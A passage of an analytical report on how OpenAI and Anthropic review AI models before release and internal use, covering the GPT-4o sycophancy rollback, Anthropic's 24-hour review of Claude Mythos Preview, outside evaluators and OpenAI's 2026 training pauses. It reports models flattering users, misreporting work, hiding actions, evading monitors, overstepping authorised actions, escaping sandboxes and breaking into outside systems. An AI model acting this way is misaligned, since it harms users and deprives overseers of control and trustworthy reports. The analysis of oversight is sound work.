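In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that test periods had become shorter still. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of o3, a new reasoning model, only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week. The best argument for longer tests is that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months in, according to a person familiar with the work cited in Windows Central's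 *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

OpenAI replied that it could finish sooner because it had automated some of the tests. This is partly convincing, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Testers of o3 could also reuse what they had learned from earlier models, so they may not have needed six months. But automation helps less with thinking of new questions, and testing that ends just before launch leaves little time to fix any problems found.

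### Tests on unfinished models

Reviewers can start earlier if the developer gives them a snapshot of the unfinished model. The risk is that the model then changes, as the 737 MAX's flight-control software did after Boeing assessed it. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI's testing of snapshots was bad practice. OpenAI said the snapshots were nearly identical to the models it released.

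The American and British governments' AI safety institutes had limited time with a version of o1, a reasoning model, before the model's release in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that this version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and often had trouble using software tools. The institutes adjusted their own software to work around these faults. The American institute then found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35% for the best older model it tested. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

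A snapshot can therefore look more dangerous than the finished model because it lacks safeguards, or less capable because its tool use is faulty. Early tests are still worth having, but reviewers need time to repeat the important ones on the final version.

Another complaint concerned tests on fine-tuned models. Testers can train a copy of a model on specialist material and see how far it improves, to find out how much it could help a determined criminal. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

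### The update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, explains how OpenAI makes these updates. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several "reward signals" score the model's answers. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

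For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their votes pushed the model towards agreement.

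The result was sycophancy, meaning the model told users what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before release, OpenAI ran several kinds of check:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
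| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Votes, preferences and how much people used it | Favourable |

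Only the hands-on testers saw signs of a problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from the other tests. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Why the warning did not stop the release

The two main accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on trials and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees. They report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the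 team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, the testers had identified the fault before release, and a longer test period wouldn't have made much difference.

OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test that measured it. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had "an entire section" against sycophancy, as Adler told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

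In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test might not have settled the matter, because a score can show that a new version flatters people more than the old one, but someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much.

OpenAI also treated the testers' unease as one consideration among several, not as a reason to stop. A bad result on a safety test could block a launch, but OpenAI used its evaluations of other misbehaviour, such as deception, mostly to track progress. Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers could not quantify their concern, while the people deciding had numbers that supported going ahead.

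The testers' doubts justified a short delay, because judging the model's manner was their job and the existing version of ChatGPT was still running. There is still a reasonable case against letting such impressions decide a release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd behaviour is common in new models, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. A company that held back every update somebody found strange would release very few. The testers could have used a few days' delay to ask both versions about a hundred bad business plans and count how many each one praised.

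The favourable user data was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up votes, then checked it with an A/B test that also measured whether users liked it. If users vote for flattery, it raises the score in both training and testing, so the A/B test could not reveal the fault the training had introduced. The commercial measures had the same bias. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who got the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which by then was an important measure of success at OpenAI.

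### A quick rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' complaints and its own monitoring showed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

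Reversing the release took much less time than the 20 months the 737 MAX was grounded. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, still had the old version, and could switch everyone back without asking them to install anything.

But the rollback corrected only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which OpenAI had released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. To remove the flattery and keep those gains, it would have had to train a new version, which would take longer than switching to an old one.

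### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to change the training, let more users try models before release and expand its tests. In a second post-mortem, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat deception, hallucination (making things up) and problems with personality or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good.

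This promise would have covered the April update if OpenAI had followed it. But it did not say who would decide whether to launch, and it did not give testers the authority to stop a launch. Managers could still hear the same warning, judge it too vague, and launch.

There is some evidence that later releases behaved better. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that October that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had evidently changed how it trained the model, which is a more fundamental fix than delaying a launch.

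OpenAI doesn't name any launch that it blocked because of a model's personality in its accounts of these events. It may have used the rule to stop a minor update without telling anyone, but outsiders can't confirm that.

The commercial pressure that had outweighed the testers' concerns also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair reason to measure return visits, but people may also return because the assistant flatters them, and the number of visits alone doesn't show which is the case.

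### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to find behavioural problems before release without writing a test for each one. The method, called Deployment Simulation, takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the candidate model write a new reply. Another AI model then checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for unfamiliar ones. After release, OpenAI can run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurately the simulation predicted its behaviour.

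The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a less flattering comparison. In its main trial, on GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as the previous one. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers improved the method and revised their figures after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the results, so these were not strictly forecasts made before release.

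| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

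The forecast for the calculator fault was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers can reduce.

The error on emotional dependence is more relevant to the GPT-4o case. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall slightly, but it rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Part of the rise may have come from changes in how people used ChatGPT, since the rates also varied from week to week under a single model. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, while dependence may build up over many. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but those experiments were preliminary.

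The method would probably have helped in April 2025, even though flattery isn't one of the 20 categories, because it is best at finding common faults and this one was common enough for users to notice within two days. Replayed conversations are also hard to distinguish from real ones, so models have less opportunity to behave well only for the test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The method is much less useful for rare disasters, since OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

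OpenAI says the simulations have informed its deployment decisions, but it does not describe a release that they stopped or delayed. In OpenAI's simulations of its own employees' coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This was not necessarily a reason to hold the model back, because a rare fault can become more frequent and still be tolerable. But without a limit set in advance, managers with a more accurate forecast are still as free to launch as they were in April 2025. METR, which tests AI models independently, made a broader point about o3. It said that testing capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*.

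### What the rollback could not undo

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. OpenAI could replace the model, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already received or undo any decisions they had based on it.

Nobody can say how much harm the April update did in its few days of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the days when the April update was in use, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it.

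By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, filed one of them in August. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the April update, so the case can't be attributed to that update alone. According to the New York Times investigation, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A lawsuit presents one side's account and doesn't by itself establish that the company is liable.

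At least one person at OpenAI had seen the wider danger years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger was also concerned about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. OpenAI and Replika later stopped working together. Krueger said that some harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Collingridge's problem of early ignorance therefore applied only in part. OpenAI could not have known in 2020 which update would flatter people, but it knew enough to test for the danger once ChatGPT had millions of users.

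Users' attachment also made ChatGPT's personality harder to change. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some people complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality again.

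## Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour review before internal use

OpenAI could move every ChatGPT user back to an older model within about a day. What a model does to its developer's own computers is harder to undo, and it can happen before the model is released to the public. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld a new model from most of its staff for 24 hours while a team checked whether it was likely to damage the company's systems. The team recommended going ahead with internal use, but the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most appeared only once staff were using the model.

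### Why staff use became a point for review

Claude Mythos Preview can work as an agent, writing and running code for long periods with little supervision. Anthropic's staff use such agents on the company's real code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists what a badly behaved model could do in that position. It could deliberately do poor safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in software, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control. A model could do all of this without being publicly released. Anthropic considered the overall risk very low, but said the model had the opportunity to do most of these things.

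Anthropic used to let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, explains that early snapshots could therefore work with the company's coding tools almost immediately. But Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic barred everyone outside a small testing group from using it as an agent until a review was complete.

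The review could block internal use of Mythos Preview, and doing so would have caused fairly little disruption. A bad result would have delayed some work inside the company, but no launch or customers would have been affected. Anthropic's staff soon used the model widely, often with broader permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models, so withdrawing it would have become more disruptive every week.

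### A dozen checks in one day

The reviewers came from alignment (which studies whether models behave as intended), interpretability (which studies their inner workings), and security. They ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel.

One was an automated audit, in which one AI model invents situations and plays the user while another scores how the tested model behaves. The team repeated the audit after altering the tested model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognise a test. This was a sensible precaution, because researchers later found signs in about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested, without saying so in its written output.

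The team also tested whether the model could complete hidden tasks unnoticed, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could reason without writing anything down. They gave it a week of real coding requests from staff, much as OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations, and reviewed its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

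The model refused to take part in these thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals. But there were some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to proceed. Anthropic's research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and staff got the model on 24 February. Anthropic's account of the review doesn't mention a veto for the testers. Research leaders can understand the evidence, but they presumably also wanted a better model for their own teams. Since the testers recommended going ahead, we can't tell from this case what would have happened if they had objected.

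### What the review missed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one, the model published internal technical material that an employee had not meant to make public. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic concluded that the model was using unacceptable means to finish the tasks people had given it, and was not following a secret plan. But the company admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions.

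Anthropic called the review a "coarse go/no-go check" and gave three reasons why it missed the most concerning behaviour:

- The automated auditor struggled to fake very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that testers would have needed a large number of them.
- Limiting access to a small group meant that the model met fewer kinds of task than it would in normal use.
- The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

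A longer window would mainly help with the third problem. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even at a rate of one in a million, a random sample of 100,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Testers can improve their odds by designing situations that provoke the behaviour, but they need some idea of what to look for.

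The danger from Mythos Preview came from its greater ability and the harder jobs staff gave it, so comparing its behavior with that of older models was also misleading. When Anthropic tested only the model's choices, every version it had used seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. A reviewer who asked only whether the new model behaved better would have approved it. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

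Even earlier, during reinforcement learning, monitors had detected milder versions of the same behaviour, but Anthropic couldn't tell how these would carry over to real work. Before training, Anthropic had also checked the training tasks for flaws that might reward cheating. It fixed many tasks but missed some, and the model trained on them. Anthropic has not measured how well this check works. The check deserves more attention because it happens early enough to prevent the model from learning to cheat.

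Anthropic planned to rehearse future reviews on an even earlier snapshot and to run more tests inside the tools its staff use, and both changes would help. It could also open access in steps, for example to a tenth of the staff for a week with limited permissions. That would give reviewers more varied work to examine before the model had full permissions.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response to the behaviour it discovered late, and had not seen the final version do anything as severe. Because post-training was still under way, internal use served as a second review, more informative than the first.

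That only works if someone notices the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests because of a mistake in how the tests were set up. Anthropic disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator. That incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The incidents happened in tests, not ordinary staff use, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on monitoring to catch what a short review misses.

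### Later models and a model that stays inside

Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review for future models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Pre-internal-deployment review process", which suggests the review had become an established procedure. The section's title alone doesn't show whether Anthropic changed the 24-hour window, the tests or the decision rule.

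The review has no separate heading in the tables of contents of two later system cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September. This is weak evidence about the practice, since Anthropic may have moved the subject to its risk reports.

Anthropic has continued to find problems by monitoring staff use. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. As before, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task.

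Review before internal use matters most for a model that is never released publicly, because a review scheduled just before public release would never happen. The August report covers one such model, Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and only for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

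Anthropic has a lot of freedom in how it reviews such models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable for a procedure that is only a few months old and already needs improving, but it also means Anthropic could shorten the review when it is in a hurry. OpenAI also reviews models before staff use them, so a common minimum standard could build on the two companies' existing procedures.

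### Withholding the model from the public

While staff were using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to give the model to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

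This decision had a much larger effect than the 24-hour review. Anthropic kept its most capable model off the general market, which its framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, two months after the announcement and three and a half months after staff got Mythos Preview. Amodei was therefore probably counting from around the start of internal use. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei cites were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

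Because of the finding about hacking, Anthropic changed who could use the model but did not remove its ability to hack. Anthropic had retrained the model to behave less recklessly, but its partners needed the hacking ability to find flaws in their own software. Removing it might also have made the model worse at programming.

Anthropic took the same approach in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that detect risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and can pass them to a weaker model. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant filters. Anthropic soon began revising the filters. Two days after the launch, it updated its system card because it had changed how Fable 5 handled requests about developing rival AI models. In September, it began allowing all customers to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities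 in source code, which the Fable 5 filters had been designed to block.

So a review after training can make a large difference when the remedy is to limit access. The limit did nothing about the risk inside Anthropic, where staff had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced the restriction.

### Outside reviews of finished models and reports

METR also got access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic's staff did. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version for a limited time in March 2026. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours, but the plausible range ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR's tests were no longer hard enough to give a precise answer.

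Much of METR's other work for Anthropic has been reviewing the company's written arguments about risk. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, one of the original and one of a revised version. In May, METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to update a public report to match changes covered in a second review. These reviews seem to have improved the documents, but the models were already in use.

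The March review also shows how hard it is to judge a model from its record. METR wrote it weeks after the public release of Opus 4.6 and relied partly on the absence of known incidents since then. The January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model, in a test before the release. It therefore doesn't contradict METR's statement, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

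METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the review questions the report's methods but agrees that the risk is low. The report covered models as of 15 July, three months before the review.

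Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the report before publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Claude, among other criticisms, called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said two of them would have merited more detail if there had been more time, but published the report anyway.

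Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not used that power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. He wanted them to examine training processes as well as finished models, which would let outside review start while the developer can still change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with a team from METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*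 (2026) explains that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require some redactions.

This is a large improvement on METR's review of Mythos 5.1 a few weeks earlier. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model for that review and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

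OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Outside review | When | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Just before release | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text |
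| Jurkovic and colleagues on the August Risk Report | Three months after the date the report covers | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Continuing, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements announced in November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | Independent; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

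None of these arrangements gives the evaluators the authority to stop training, internal use or release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published before the October announcement, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued that this makes METR's presence close to worthless. Gyges points out that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

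Gyges is right about the authority but too dismissive of the access. People who can look around inside a company may notice things its managers would not think to report, and freedom to publish makes those things harder to ignore. Even the request for transcripts led Anthropic to an incident its own search had missed. But the developer chooses who gets access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic excluded the UK AI Security Institute from testing that model before release, the first time it had done so.

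The first results of deeper access came on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

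On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so METR's review may or may not have influenced the decision. If Anthropic had disagreed, METR could have published its objection, but the models would have stayed in use.

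## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026: review before a model is finished

Anthropic's 24-hour review began once a model was good enough for staff to use. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of unfinished models, after agents got past the controls meant to contain them. At that stage a developer can still change much of a model's behavior. OpenAI used the pauses mainly to rebuild its training environment, which made training safer but did less to change the models.

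### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers models' abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. Before a release, staff test the model for these abilities and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges how capable the model is and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards, or it can ask for more evidence.

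The group cannot order a stop. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, accepts or rejects the group's recommendations and can also decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board could stop a release this way, but only if directors heard about a disputed decision in time and were willing to overrule the chief executive.

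Under the framework, the group should also disrupt work as little as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, but it encourages reviewers to favour small corrections.

The group relies on other staff for its evidence, and accounts differ on what has happened to them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the team still exists.

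### When safeguards must be ready

The framework has two thresholds. A model with a "High" ability makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely. In cybersecurity, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model with a "Critical" ability creates an unprecedented danger. For example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. For these models, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release them.

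OpenAI must review a Critical model before training is over. Most of the review of a High model can wait until afterwards, but OpenAI must protect the model's weights from theft during development. It must also guard against misbehaviour before staff make large-scale use of a model with High hacking ability.

To apply the Critical rule, OpenAI has to recognise a Critical model before training ends. The framework provides for testing a snapshot when forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development, so early review depends on a good forecast. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but did not describe them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

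### The July break-in and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure the full extent of the risk. Several models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's safety practices.

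According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments, and OpenAI had then been warned that its training approach could lead to an incident like this one. If the report is right, OpenAI learned of the risk early and did too little about it, as NASA did with the O-rings.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical hacking ability.

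On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research systems and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, the company said in the statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Staff were training and testing models on a smaller scale to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. OpenAI also stopped work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that safety research had priority in the move.

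The halt was partial, and Astra was not delayed for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) mentioned the release in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That was less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the pause.

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI said it had strengthened Astra's. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required while preparing to launch one.

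### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to shut it down manually.

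According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had announced a month earlier that staff must pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Unless staff at first mistook this alert for a false alarm, they missed that limit by about two hours. The monitoring had worked well, and staff had the authority to stop the run, but OpenAI could not yet count on stopping a run quickly.

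OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent points in its systems. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, a much stronger response than adding a safeguard.

News reports at the time gave a somewhat different reason for the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) linked it to agents' unexpected activity on government websites, which OpenAI had also recently disclosed. Both problems may have contributed, but the dates fit the chatbot incident best.

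On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. In April 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4o without delay despite testers' unease. The comparison suggests that OpenAI's reviewers had gained influence, though the company also had political reasons to look cautious. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and their companies were under pressure to take responsibility for their models.

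### Isolation, monitoring and a central stop

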